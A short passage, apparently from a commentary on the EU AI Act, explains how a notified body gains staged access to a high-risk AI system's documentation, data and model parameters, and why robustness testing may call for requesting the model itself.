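For systems that need a notified body, the 2024 text of the Act grants that body access in stages. The body starts with the documentation and has full access to the training and test data where this is relevant to its task. It can demand further tests, or run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It gets the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable means have proved insufficient. This protects trade secrets and avoids unnecessary work, but a weakness that only white-box tests would reveal may go undetected in the earlier stages. A notified body that wants to check resistance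 to attack therefore has to ask at the start which attacks the provider adapted to its own defences and, if there were none, treat that as a reason to request the model.
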